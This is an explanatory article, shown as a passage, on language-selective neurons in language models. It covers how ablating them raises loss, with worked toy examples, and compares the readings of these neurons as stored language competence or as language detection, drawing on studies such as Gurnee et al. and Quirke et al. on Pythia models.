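# Language-specific neurons and what ablating them does to a model's loss

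## Neurons, ablation and the two ways to read a loss increase

Language-specific neurons are units in a language model that are active mostly on text in one language, such as French or German. When researchers switch off the neurons for one language, the model gets worse at predicting text in that language, while its predictions in other languages change little. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) took this pattern as evidence that a model's proficiency in a language depends mainly on a small subset of its neurons. The same pattern could also arise if the neurons only signal which language the text is in, while the vocabulary and grammar are stored elsewhere in the model and go unused without that signal.

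Most papers call these neurons language-specific. "Language-selective" is the more cautious term, because researchers usually identify them by their activity, and activity alone doesn't show what a neuron does for the model.

### What a neuron computes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each position has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in turn takes its input from this stream and adds its output back to it (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023). Attention layers move information between positions. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately and hold about two thirds of the model's parameters.

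A neuron, in this literature, is one unit of a feed-forward layer. It has a set of input weights. The layer multiplies the numbers in the stream by these weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function that keeps negative sums at or near zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation for that token. The neuron also has an output vector, which stays the same for every token. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write the output of the whole layer as a sum over its neurons:

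layer output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, vᵢ is its output vector and b is a constant. Many recent models first multiply each activation by a second weighted sum of the inputs, which changes the values of a but not the form of the equation. A model with 70 million parameters has about 12,000 neurons, while Meta's largest LLaMA-2 model has about 2.29 million.

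According to the equation, a neuron can only change how much of one fixed vector it adds at a given token. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found that a neuron's input weights (its "key") tend to match a pattern in the text, and that its output vector (its "value") tends to favour tokens likely to come right after that pattern, particularly in the upper layers. Such a neuron stores a small piece of knowledge about the language. An output vector can also act as a signal to later layers without favouring any particular next token, and the same equation describes both cases.

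### What the loss measures

Loss is the standard score for next-token prediction. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the loss at one position as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss on a text as the average over its positions. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0 when the model gives the true token a probability of 1, 0.69 nats when the probability is 0.5, and 3.0 nats when it is 0.05. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5 nats.

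Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20. A rise of d nats multiplies the perplexity by e to the power d, whatever the starting point. Papers report the damage from switching off neurons in nats, in perplexity or as a percentage of the original loss, and converting a percentage requires knowing the original loss. For example, Gurnee and colleagues report an 8% rise on French text after switching off one neuron in a small model. If the original loss was 3 nats, 8% is 0.24 nats, and the perplexity grows by a factor of about 1.27, from 20 to 25.5. If it was 2 nats, the same 8% is 0.16 nats, and the factor is 1.17.

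Raw differences in perplexity can also be misleading, because two languages with different starting perplexities can show the same difference after quite unequal damage. An increase from 20 to 25 and an increase from 5 to 10 are both five points of perplexity, but the first adds 0.22 nats to the loss and the second adds 0.69.

The average also doesn't show which tokens became harder to predict. A rise of 0.24 nats could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that the loss rose by 2.4 nats on one token in ten and stayed the same on the rest.

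### Ablation and the damage matrix

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a fixed value while the model runs, so that all later layers compute with the replacement. The weights don't change. The fixed value can be zero (zero ablation, which Tang and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues used) or the neuron's average activation on some reference text (mean ablation). For example, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, held a German neuron at its average on English text. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define a component's importance as the gap in performance between the ablated model and the full one. They score both against the full model's own predictions, whereas studies of language neurons generally score both against the true next token.

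In the equation above, setting neuron i to a value c changes the layer's output by (c − aᵢ)vᵢ, which is small if the activation was already close to c. Setting a neuron to zero therefore cannot raise the loss on English much if the neuron already stays near zero on English text, whatever it does on German. This means that other languages are spared in large part because of how researchers chose the neurons, so the result is weaker evidence of specialised function than it looks. The size of the loss increase on German is more informative, because a neuron can be very active on German text and still make no difference to the predictions.

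Researchers usually present the results in a table, here called a damage matrix. Each row is a set of ablated neurons, each column is a test language, and each cell gives the rise in loss or perplexity. Tang and colleagues use this layout, and so does *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025). The diagonal cells show the effect on the target language, the one for which researchers selected the neurons. If the diagonal values are much larger than the rest, ablating each set mainly hurts its own target language. Large values across a whole row suggest that the model needs those neurons regardless of language. If a whole column has large values, the model's performance in that language is probably easy to damage. An extra row gives a baseline from ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons, which had a negligible effect in the culture-neuron experiments.

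A matrix of loss increases can have a strong diagonal overall even when one row shows no clear language-specific effect. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ablated Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 models and tested each model on both languages. In one example sentence, removing the Chinese-selective neurons raised the loss by 10.7 nats in Chinese and 0.5 in English. For each set of neurons, which corresponds to one row of the matrix, they subtracted the loss increase in the other language from the increase in the target language. This difference was significantly positive in all 17 models for the Chinese row, but in only five for the English row. The sum of the two differences was positive in all 17.

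Their figures for Llama-3.1-70B show how this can happen. The Chinese row gives +8.8 nats and the English row −4.2. By the point estimate, removing the "English" neurons raised the loss more on Chinese than on English, although the English figure is too noisy to distinguish from zero. Adding the rows gives +4.6 and cancels any damage to Chinese that both ablations cause equally, leaving the extra harm that removing each set does to its own language. The two figures are what we would get if removing each set raised the loss on its own language by an extra 2.3 nats, and removing either set raised the loss on Chinese by a further 6.5 nats.

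The result also depends on how the neurons are chosen. Wu and colleagues ranked neurons mainly by an estimate of how strongly each one affects the loss. In nine of the models, they also tried ranking neurons by how strongly they fire for a language, and Chinese and English were then each significant in seven of the nine. They attribute the disagreement to neurons that are highly active for a language without being "causally load-bearing".

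### Stored competence or detection

The stored-competence reading is that the ablated neurons hold knowledge of the language, and the loss increases because ablation removes it. Tang and colleagues start from this view. They posit, by analogy with Broca's and Wernicke's areas in the human brain, that some regions of the model handle "language-specific vocabulary, grammar, and idiomatic expressions" and others hold knowledge common to all languages.

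The detection reading is that the neurons signal that the text is, say, German, while other parts of the model store the knowledge of German. This signal is useful because languages share tokens. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "context neurons" for neurons that track the kind of text a token appears in, and suggest that one role of these neurons is to disambiguate tokens. One of them is active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

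For a single neuron, the detection reading is initially more plausible, because one fixed vector cannot store a whole vocabulary. It could at most favour a batch of common German tokens all at once. That argument loses its force for sets of several thousand neurons, the number that Tang and colleagues found for most languages in the largest LLaMA-2, because a set of that size could store a good deal of information.

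The readings lead to different expectations once one looks beyond the loss.

| What to examine | If the neurons store competence | If the neurons detect the language |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers | Much of the damage comes from what the neurons themselves write to the stream | Later neurons that hold German continuations fall silent, and restoring their normal activations undoes most of the damage |
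| Task scores | Understanding and question answering in the language fall along with prediction | Scores can hold up where the model can still identify the language from other cues |
| Output language | The model goes on writing the language, with wrong words and faulty grammar | The model slips into another language and writes it fluently; boosting the neurons pulls it towards the target language |
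| Changed script | Neurons that hold grammar still matter when the same language appears in other letters | Neurons that go by the letters fall silent, and may fire on other languages in the original script |

These expectations are less strict than a table makes them look. A neuron in an early layer might store something about German words and still affect the output mostly through later layers, so an effect that runs through those layers does not rule out storage. A neuron that stores what follows a particular German token will stop activating when transliteration replaces that token, just as a script detector would. A model that had lost its German might also answer in English because it could still produce English. Ablation itself may also do harm, because the fixed value can give later layers false or contradictory information about the input. Li and Janson call this effect "spoofing"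 and distinguish it from the deletion of information.

### A toy case

A small invented model makes the difficulty concrete. The word "fast" exists in both German and English. In German it means "almost", and a common continuation is "alle" ("all"); in English a common continuation is "food". Component S stores the German continuation. Neuron D is active, with value 1, on German text and has value 0 on English text. The activation of S is

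S = max(0, g + D − 1)

where g is 1 if the last token was "fast" and 0 otherwise. S is therefore active only after "fast" and only while D is on. When S is active, it multiplies the odds of "alle" by 19. Without it the odds are 1 to 19, a probability of 0.05. With it they are even, a probability of 0.5.

Now set S to zero. On German text the probability of "alle" drops from 0.5 to 0.05, and the loss at that token rises by ln(0.5/0.05) = ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Put S back and set D to zero instead. S now computes max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, the probability drops to the same 0.05 and the loss rises by the same 2.3 nats. English text is untouched both times, because S and D were already at zero there. If English has a matching pair, S′ for "food" and D′ to switch it on, the full results at these tokens are:

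| Ablated component | Rise in loss, German | Rise in loss, English |
|---|---|---|
| S (stores the German continuation) | 2.3 | 0 |
| S′ (stores the English continuation) | 0 | 2.3 |
| D (switches S on) | 2.3 | 0 |
| D′ (switches S′ on) | 0 | 2.3 |

The top two rows form the damage matrix for the components that store something, and the bottom two form the matrix for the switches. The two matrices are identical, each with a perfect diagonal, so a diagonal alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right. Averaging over a longer text would not help. If one German token in ten depended on a pair like this, either ablation would raise the average loss by the same 0.23 nats.

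Selecting neurons by their activity does not separate S from D either, since both are active only on German. A selection rule can even favour D, the switch. Tang and colleagues kept only neurons that were active on a large share of the tokens in at least one language, more than 51.5% in the largest LLaMA-2. D would easily meet that threshold, but S would not, because it responds to a single word.

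Intervening on D and S at the same time does distinguish them. Ablating D while holding S at its normal value of 1 returns the probability of "alle" to 0.5, whereas ablating S while holding D at 1 leaves it at 0.05. Ablating both raises the loss by 2.3 nats, the same as ablating either one alone, so adding the two separate increases would count the same loss twice.

Quirke and colleagues found a real case like this in Pythia 70M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI. Some of its late-layer neurons continue common German word sequences, but only when one particular German neuron in an earlier layer is active.

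## Removing one French neuron from models of different sizes

The simplest ablation removes a single neuron. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues removed one that is active on French text. Tang and colleagues later removed hundreds of language neurons.

The experiment used seven models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest has 6 layers and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 32 layers and 524,288 neurons. EleutherAI trained every model on the same text, in the same order and for the same number of steps, so the larger models were trained on no more French than the smaller ones.

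### Finding the neuron

The French text came from Europarl, a collection of European parliamentary proceedings. Gurnee and colleagues took 28,084 sequences of 512 tokens in nine languages: Swedish, Portuguese, German, English, French, Spanish, Greek, Italian and Dutch. Each sequence started at a random point in its document, because the opening can reveal the speaker's country.

For each sequence, they averaged every neuron's activation over all the tokens. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. A probe restricted to one neuron has only that neuron's average activation ā to go on:

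P(French) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wā + c))

Training sets w and c. The probe then labels a sequence French if the neuron's average activation falls on one side of a threshold. To keep the search manageable, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes only on the 1,024 neurons in each layer whose average activation differed most between French and the other languages.

They scored each probe by its F1 on sequences that it had not seen in training. F1 combines precision, the share of sequences labelled French that really are French, with recall, the share of French sequences that the probe finds:

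F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set has 900 sequences, 100 of them French, and the probe labels 110 as French, 95 of them correctly. Precision is 95/110, or 0.86, recall is 0.95, and F1 is 0.90. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a probe that labeled nothing as French would still be right 89% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 features, most of them unrelated to language identity. Across those features, a well-chosen neuron had an average F1 of about 0.83 and a random one about 0.57.

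A neuron with a high F1 on averaged activations may not respond to French in general, since a neuron active only on French nouns would also have a higher average on French text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the activation on every token, and found neurons that are active on nearly all the tokens of one language and few others. A probe could also detect a style or topic instead of the language, because all the sequences are parliamentary speech on similar topics.

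### What else the neuron responds to

The French neuron also activates outside French text, on French names and other tokens strongly linked to France. Gurnee and colleagues regard these exceptions as consistent with the neuron's main role. However, the exceptions show that the neuron doesn't respond only to the language of the surrounding text, because if it did, it would stay off when a French name appears in an English article.

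Gurnee and colleagues believe the neuron responds to a single feature but stress that this is extremely hard to prove. Proving it would require defining what counts as French and checking the neuron against that definition over billions of tokens. If the neuron also responds to something very rare, random samples and averages will almost certainly miss it.

Two other neurons in the study were easy to misidentify. One identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section titles, which were too rare in the comparison text to lower the score. The other, in an early layer of Pythia 70M, was active on many unrelated word sequences. But in 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at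 those 20 could easily have taken it for a German neuron.

The same problem limits what the ablation can show. If a neuron has a second, rare function, removing the neuron will do damage that a test on parliamentary speech in nine languages is unlikely to reveal.

### What happened to the loss

Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron to zero on every token and compared the loss with that of the intact model. In Pythia 70M, this raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and had almost no effect in other contexts. In Pythia 6.9B, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. If the larger model's original loss was 2 nats, that is a rise of 0.004 nats, which increases perplexity by 0.4%.

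The two numbers are hard to compare because the 8% is for French, while Gurnee and colleagues do not name the context for the 0.2%. Their additional examples of language neurons come from the 70M model, while those from the 6.9B model are neurons that distinguish sources of text, such as patent documents. The 0.2% may therefore be for a patent neuron. US patents are written in English, and a model without its patent neuron can still use everything it knows about English, so we would expect a small effect even if the two models were the same size. A French neuron probably matters less in a model with 43 times as many neurons, but we can't tell how much less from these two figures.

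An 8% rise is large for one neuron out of 12,288. As in the toy case, we can't tell from the loss alone whether the neuron makes French tokens more likely directly or by activating later neurons. Quirke and colleagues examined this question for their German neuron.

### Telling shared tokens apart

Gurnee and colleagues proposed that such neurons disambiguate tokens. They based this on comparing each token's activations across contexts and sorting the tokens by the size of the difference. Their clearest example is the neuron for "return" in Go code, in layer 6 of Pythia 1B.

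Their example from natural languages is "Die", which is a verb in English and a common word in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A model could have one neuron that detects Dutch and another that is active only if the text is Dutch and the current token is "Die". Component S in the toy case above follows the same rule.

This proposal fits the detection reading, but the evidence for it is indirect. The neuron's activations carry information that could separate the two uses of a token, and removing the neuron makes French predictions worse. Neither result shows that the damage comes from confusion over shared tokens. A direct check would split the rise in loss by position. If the neuron mainly disambiguates tokens, the loss should rise much more right after tokens that French shares with other languages than after tokens that occur only in French.

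A later experiment shows that language signals do depend on the surrounding text. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features, each of which is a direction in the residual stream. They took sentences ending in a noun and swapped the noun for its equivalent in another language. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, a Spanish opening raised the Spanish feature's activation on French and Korean nouns and lowered the French feature's activation on French nouns. Disambiguation requires this kind of dependence on context, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the signals to disambiguate.

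### Why the effect might shrink with size

There are at least three reasons why removing one French neuron could do less damage in a larger model.

The first is redundancy, meaning that other neurons may carry the same signal. A one-neuron probe is bad at detecting this because it picks the best neuron and ignores any others that would have done nearly as well. Gurnee and colleagues suspected redundancy when they removed neurons that track facts about people, such as their occupation, and the model's answers barely changed. They also considered that the model might have already computed the fact before reaching those neurons.

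In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found many near-duplicate neurons in replications of OpenAI's GPT-2. In one model, 105 neurons responded to the start of a text, and many others were always active on non-English text. Very few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights, which the researchers took as support for two explanations. The neurons may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones, or each may give a slightly noisy estimate of the same thing, making them more accurate together than alone. The small GPT-2 model had more duplication than the medium one, so duplication did not simply increase with size.

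A second possibility is that larger models split a broad feature into narrower ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a small model that might have one neuron for all text in capital letters, while a larger model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. Similarly, a larger model could replace one French neuron with several for different kinds of French text. Tang and colleagues observed a related trend, in which neurons in larger models tend to specialise in one language instead of being shared by two or more. However, their finding concerns divisions between languages, not within one.

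The third explanation is that a larger model spreads the same work over more neurons, so each contributes less. Dividing 8% by 43, the ratio of the neuron counts, gives 0.19%, very close to the reported 0.2%, but two rounded figures that may not concern the same kind of text are poor evidence for a scaling law. Having many neurons also doesn't guarantee that each one matters little. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that altering a handful of neurons can cripple a model's language abilities. In a model with 70 billion parameters, its search method identified three critical neurons from English input and three from French input.

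Removing one neuron at a time can't separate these explanations, because all three predict a small effect. Removing neurons together can help. Imagine two neurons that jointly account for 0.24 nats of loss on French:

| How the two neurons work | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Where the loss rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough by itself | 0 | 0.24 | Wherever the model needs the signal |
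| Each handles a different kind of French text | 0.12 | 0.24 | On different tokens for each neuron |
| Each does half the work everywhere | 0.12 | 0.24 | On the same tokens for both |

Real models won't behave this neatly, partly because later layers can make up for some of the missing signal. But if removing the neurons together does clearly more damage than the sum of removing each one separately, each could probably make up for the loss of the others. With both splitting and spreading, the sum roughly matches the joint damage, and telling the two apart requires looking at individual tokens. Gurnee and colleagues' ablations provide neither comparison, so all three explanations remain possible.

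Deng and colleagues removed two French features from Gemma 2 2B, both separately and together. In some layers, removing both raised the French loss by more than the sum of the separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. This is good evidence that signals for a language can be redundant. It doesn't show that redundancy grows with model size, which would require the same test on a series of models like Pythia.

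### Newer models

Later experiments have mostly removed groups of neurons or features. The closest figure to a single-neuron result in a newer model comes from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), which selected 2,972 neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B across seven languages, about 425 per language. Replacing the activations of a language's neurons with their average on the other languages raised the loss in that language by 1.2 nats on average, more than tripling the perplexity. Dividing that increase evenly among the neurons gives roughly 0.003 nats each, similar to the 0.004 nats estimated above for Pythia 6.9B.

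Removing one neuron alone could raise the loss by more or less than this average. If the neurons are redundant, removing just one would raise it by less than 0.003 nats. If some of them only matter when others are active, as with the switch and the store in the toy case, removing one could raise it by more. The group result shows that language-selective neurons can together be very important to a large model even if each one accounts for very little of the loss.

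Single directions in the residual stream can have much larger effects. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for features that are consistently active on a language but not on random token sequences, and typically found fewer than five per language. Removing the top two at a single layer substantially raised the loss in the target language and had a negligible effect on the others.

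This is compatible with a tiny effect from removing one neuron. To remove a feature, Wong and colleagues subtracted everything in the stream that lay along its direction:

x′ = x − (d·x)d

Here x is the stream at one position and d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Many neurons and attention layers may have written to that direction, and the subtraction removes all their contributions at once. A larger model could therefore depend on a French signal as much as a small one does, but far less on any one neuron that helps produce it.

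English was the exception in these experiments, as removing its features barely changed the loss in most layers. Wong and colleagues think this may be because English is entangled with general concepts and spread over many features.

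## Tracing what a German neuron does to later layers

Quirke and colleagues traced how ablating a German neuron harms the predictions of Pythia 70M, the smallest model in the French experiment. They separated the neuron's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers. They also followed the neuron through training using checkpoints, copies of the model that EleutherAI saved along the way. Early in training, the model could already complete many German word sequences without the neuron, but it later came to depend on the neuron to complete them.

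### One influential neuron among 229

Quirke and colleagues searched for neurons whose activations distinguish German from English, using one-neuron probes and F1 scores as in the French experiment. For each neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, then trained the probe on 16,000 of them and scored it on the other 4,000. At one or more checkpoints, 229 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85, just under 2% of the model's neurons. Most soon lost their selectivity, with a steep drop between checkpoints 10 and 15.

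The most accurate German neuron was L3N669, whose F1 reached 0.97. The name means neuron 669 in layer 3, which is the fourth of six layers because numbering starts at zero. In the fully trained model, holding L3N669 at its average activation on English text raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

Quirke and colleagues ablated the other 228 neurons one at a time, and most of these ablations had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. A neuron can therefore detect German well and still barely affect the model's predictions. Its output might be too weak to matter, later layers might not respond to it, or other neurons might carry the same signal. The measurements come from only every tenth checkpoint, so a neuron that was selective only between checkpoints 10 and 15 has at most one or two measurements from that period.

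It is unclear why the model learns so many German neurons that it barely uses. Quirke and colleagues compare them to neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class of image, which also form early in training and later disappear.

The probes compared German only with English, so a neuron active on every language except English would pass this test just as one active only on German would. The results show that L3N669 separates German from English, but it might also respond to Dutch or French.

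### Splitting the loss with cached activations

A neuron can affect the model's prediction directly, because its output vector stays in the residual stream and contributes to the final prediction. It can also have an indirect effect, because later layers take the stream as input and changing the neuron can change what they add to it. Quirke and colleagues measured both effects with a method from *The Hydra Effect* by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023).

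Let a be the neuron's normal activation at some token and c its average on English text. Let R(a) stand for everything the later layers compute when the activation is a, and R(c) for what they compute when it is c. The loss depends on both the neuron and the later layers, so we can write it as L(neuron, later layers):

intact loss = L(a, R(a))

total effect = L(c, R(c)) − L(a, R(a))

direct effect = L(c, R(a)) − L(a, R(a))

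indirect effect = L(a, R(c)) − L(a, R(a))

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The direct and indirect effects depend on combinations of activations that never occur when the model runs normally, so measuring each one takes two runs on the same text.

To measure the direct effect, the researchers run the intact model and save ("cache") the activations of all later layers. They then run the model again with the neuron held at c and replace the later layers' activations with the saved ones. Because the later layers contribute exactly what they did in the intact model, any rise in loss comes from the neuron's own output.

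To measure the indirect effect, the researchers run the model with the neuron held at c and save the later layers' activations. They then run the model again with the neuron at its normal value, but insert the saved activations into the later layers. Because the neuron's own output is intact, any rise in loss comes from the later layers.

This method distinguishes the two components in the toy case above, which had identical damage matrices. Ablating the switch D has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 2.3 nats. Ablating S, which stores the continuation, has a direct effect of 2.3 nats and an indirect effect of 0.

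The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total. Suppose the intact model gives the true token a probability of 0.5, which is odds of 1 to 1. Losing the neuron's own output halves the odds, and the change in the later layers divides them by 10:

| What changes | Odds of the true token | Probability | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's own output only | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
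| Later layers only | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.70 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.35 |

The separate increases add up to 2.11 nats, less than the total of 2.35, because loss isn't linear in the odds. We should therefore be careful with statements such as "70% of the damage is indirect", even when the measurements are exact.

Self-repair, in which later layers partly compensate for an ablation, is another reason to measure the effects separately. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect as a result, so an ordinary ablation can understate how much a component contributes. Inserting saved activations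 prevents the later layers from compensating, so self-repair doesn't distort the direct effect. The indirect effect still combines any harm in the later layers with any repair.

On ordinary German text, Quirke and colleagues found that both effects of L3N669 were large.

### The direct effect: a boost to common German tokens

At the end of a transformer, the model turns the residual stream into one score per token, called a logit. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it does this by multiplying the stream by a vector uₜ for each token t. One unit of a neuron's activation therefore adds a fixed amount to the logit of each token:

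boost for token t = v · uₜ

where v is the neuron's output vector. Adding x to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by eˣ. The calculation, known as direct logit attribution, uses only the model's weights and doesn't require running the model on any text.

Quirke and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens containing letters in German and in English parliamentary text. They dropped those frequent in both languages, which left 188 for each. L3N669 strongly boosted the German tokens on average, while its average boost to the English ones stayed close to zero throughout training.

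By itself, the neuron makes common German tokens more likely whenever the text is German. That is a small piece of knowledge about German, so the stored-competence reading is partly right even for this neuron. But the boosts are the same after every word, so they can't encode a rule of grammar or even a two-word phrase, which both depend on the preceding words.

It is also unclear how much information about token frequencies the neuron encodes. An average over 188 tokens would look the same whether the neuron boosted frequent tokens more or boosted all of them equally. In the first case, the neuron would encode roughly how frequent each German token is. In the second, it would mostly shift probability from other languages to German, and the rest of the model would determine which German tokens are more likely. Comparing each token's boost with its frequency in German text would help distinguish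 the two cases.

### The indirect effect: completing German trigrams

To find out what the later layers do with the neuron's signal, Quirke and colleagues looked for places in German text where ablating L3N669 greatly increased the loss through its effect on those layers. They focused on trigrams, sequences of three tokens in which the first two predict the third. Because tokens are often pieces of words, a single long word can be a trigram.

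The researchers kept trigrams for which the intact model predicted the last token well, the ablation substantially raised the loss on that token, and the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. They then tested each trigram outside its original sentence by placing it after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German tokens. Such a prompt is clearly German but has no coherent meaning, so if the model can still predict the third token, it is probably relying on the first two tokens and the fact that the text is German.

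For the 189 trigrams in the final set, the rise in loss came from the indirect effect. Quirke and colleagues call these trigrams contextual n-grams. In their account, neurons in later layers detect the beginning of a common German sequence and boost its continuation, but only if L3N669 is active. S and D work this way in the toy case. In an early abstract, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, they describe the German neuron as one that can "unlock" these sequences.

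The account is less precise about where the model stores the continuations. The abstract refers to "late layer neurons", but Quirke and colleagues also note that the contextual n-grams don't correspond to individual neurons. Each trigram probably depends on a combination of several neurons. The later layers also include attention, and the split of the loss doesn't separate attention's share of the indirect effect from that of the feed-forward neurons.

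L3N669 could not store the 189 continuations itself, because its output vector is the same after every pair of tokens. The output of some other component must depend on the pair.

### The order of events in training

Quirke and colleagues measured the neuron's selectivity, the trigram loss and the effect of ablation throughout training:

| Checkpoint | Predictions and selectivity | Effect of ablating L3N669 |
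|---|---|---|
| About 10 | Loss drops sharply on German, English and the trigrams; most of the German neurons appear | Little or none on the trigrams |
| 13 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.9 | Low |
| 20 | Trigram loss is already close to its final value | 0.4% on German text, negligible on the trigrams |
| 30 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97 | Starts to become noticeable on the trigrams |
| 100 | Trigram loss has improved only marginally | More than 10% on German text |
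| End of training | Trigram loss is still roughly flat | Trigram loss more than doubles |

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explains that EleutherAI spaced the early checkpoints much more closely than the later ones. The model therefore reached checkpoint 10 very early in training.

Doubling the loss on a token squares the probability the model assigns to it, so a probability of 0.9 drops to 0.81 and one of 0.3 drops to 0.09.

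The intact model predicts the trigrams only slightly better at the end of training than at checkpoint 20. Ablating the same neuron does almost nothing at checkpoint 20, but more than doubles the loss at the end. The damage grew because the rest of the model came to depend more on the neuron, not because the model learned the trigrams much better.

The toy case can reproduce this with one modification. Let the activation of S be

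S = max(0, g + wD − w)

where w measures how strongly S depends on D. As before, g is 1 after "fast" and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 on German text and 0 on English text. S now multiplies the odds of "alle" by 19 to the power S. At w = 0, S ignores the language. At w = 1, the formula is the original one. Suppose that training slowly raises w from 0 to 1:

| w | Loss on "alle" in German | Same loss with D set to zero | Factor by which S raises the odds of "alle" after the English "fast" |
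|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.68 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 1 |

On German text D equals 1, so w cancels out and the loss stays at 0.69 nats. The loss added by ablating D rises from 0 to 2.3 nats, even though S stores the same continuation throughout.

The last column may explain something that puzzled Quirke and colleagues, which is why training would produce this dependence when it doesn't improve the trigram predictions. They suspect that the dependence reduces interference. A small model has to represent more word sequences than it has neurons, so the sequences share neurons, and unrelated text can partly activate the wrong ones. Requiring a German signal would suppress these false activations. If so, the benefit should appear mainly on text where the sequences don't belong, such as English, and measuring only the German trigrams would miss it. They present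 this explanation as speculation and did not test it.

### How far the inference holds

Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the trigrams. They chose sequences on which the ablation greatly increases the loss, so the final doubling is weak evidence about German trigrams in general. Part of the increase over training could also come from selection, since the trigrams that depend most on the neuron at the end will tend to have depended on it less at other times. But the ablation's effect also grew on ordinary German text, from a 0.4% increase in loss to over 10%. Selection can't explain that growth, because nobody chose those passages for their dependence on L3N669.

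Redundancy is harder to rule out. Around checkpoint 10 the model had many German neurons, so the trigrams might already have depended on a German signal that ablating one neuron didn't disrupt. Dependence on L3N669 would then have grown as the others disappeared. The timing is some evidence against this, because most of the others had lost their selectivity by checkpoint 15 and the effect on the trigrams remained negligible until about checkpoint 30. But some German neurons survived, and the model could also carry the signal in combinations of neurons that one-neuron probes don't detect. Ablating all the German neurons together at checkpoint 20 would better test whether the trigrams were independent of the language signal at that point.

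The flat trigram loss also doesn't establish whether the same components stored the trigrams throughout training. The model could have learned them in one set of neurons and later moved them to another set that depends on L3N669. In that case, the final knowledge would still be mostly outside L3N669, for the reason given above, but training would have done more than connect two finished parts.

It is also unclear whether the timing is a quirk of how EleutherAI trained the model. The sudden improvement near checkpoint 10 coincides with the learning-rate warm-up, an initial phase when updates to the weights gradually get larger, and Quirke and colleagues think the warm-up might partly explain the improvement. They traced one neuron in one model. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reports that ten independently trained copies of Pythia 70M are publicly available and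 describes a version with a much longer warm-up. Repeating the experiment on these models would show whether a comparable German neuron appears each time and whether the model comes to depend on it equally late.

Model size also matters, since a model as small as Pythia 70M probably relies on short word sequences far more than a modern one does. But models in general seem to learn such sequences early in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) builds on evidence that models fit increasingly long token sequences as training proceeds, and finds consistent phases in models of different sizes. It is less certain that those sequences depend on a language neuron in larger models. If the dependence exists to reduce crowding, a model with more neurons might need it less, or it might store so many more sequences that the crowding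 is just as bad.

### Tracing in larger models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the split between a language neuron's direct and indirect effects on the loss in a larger model. Several have traced related signals using different measures.

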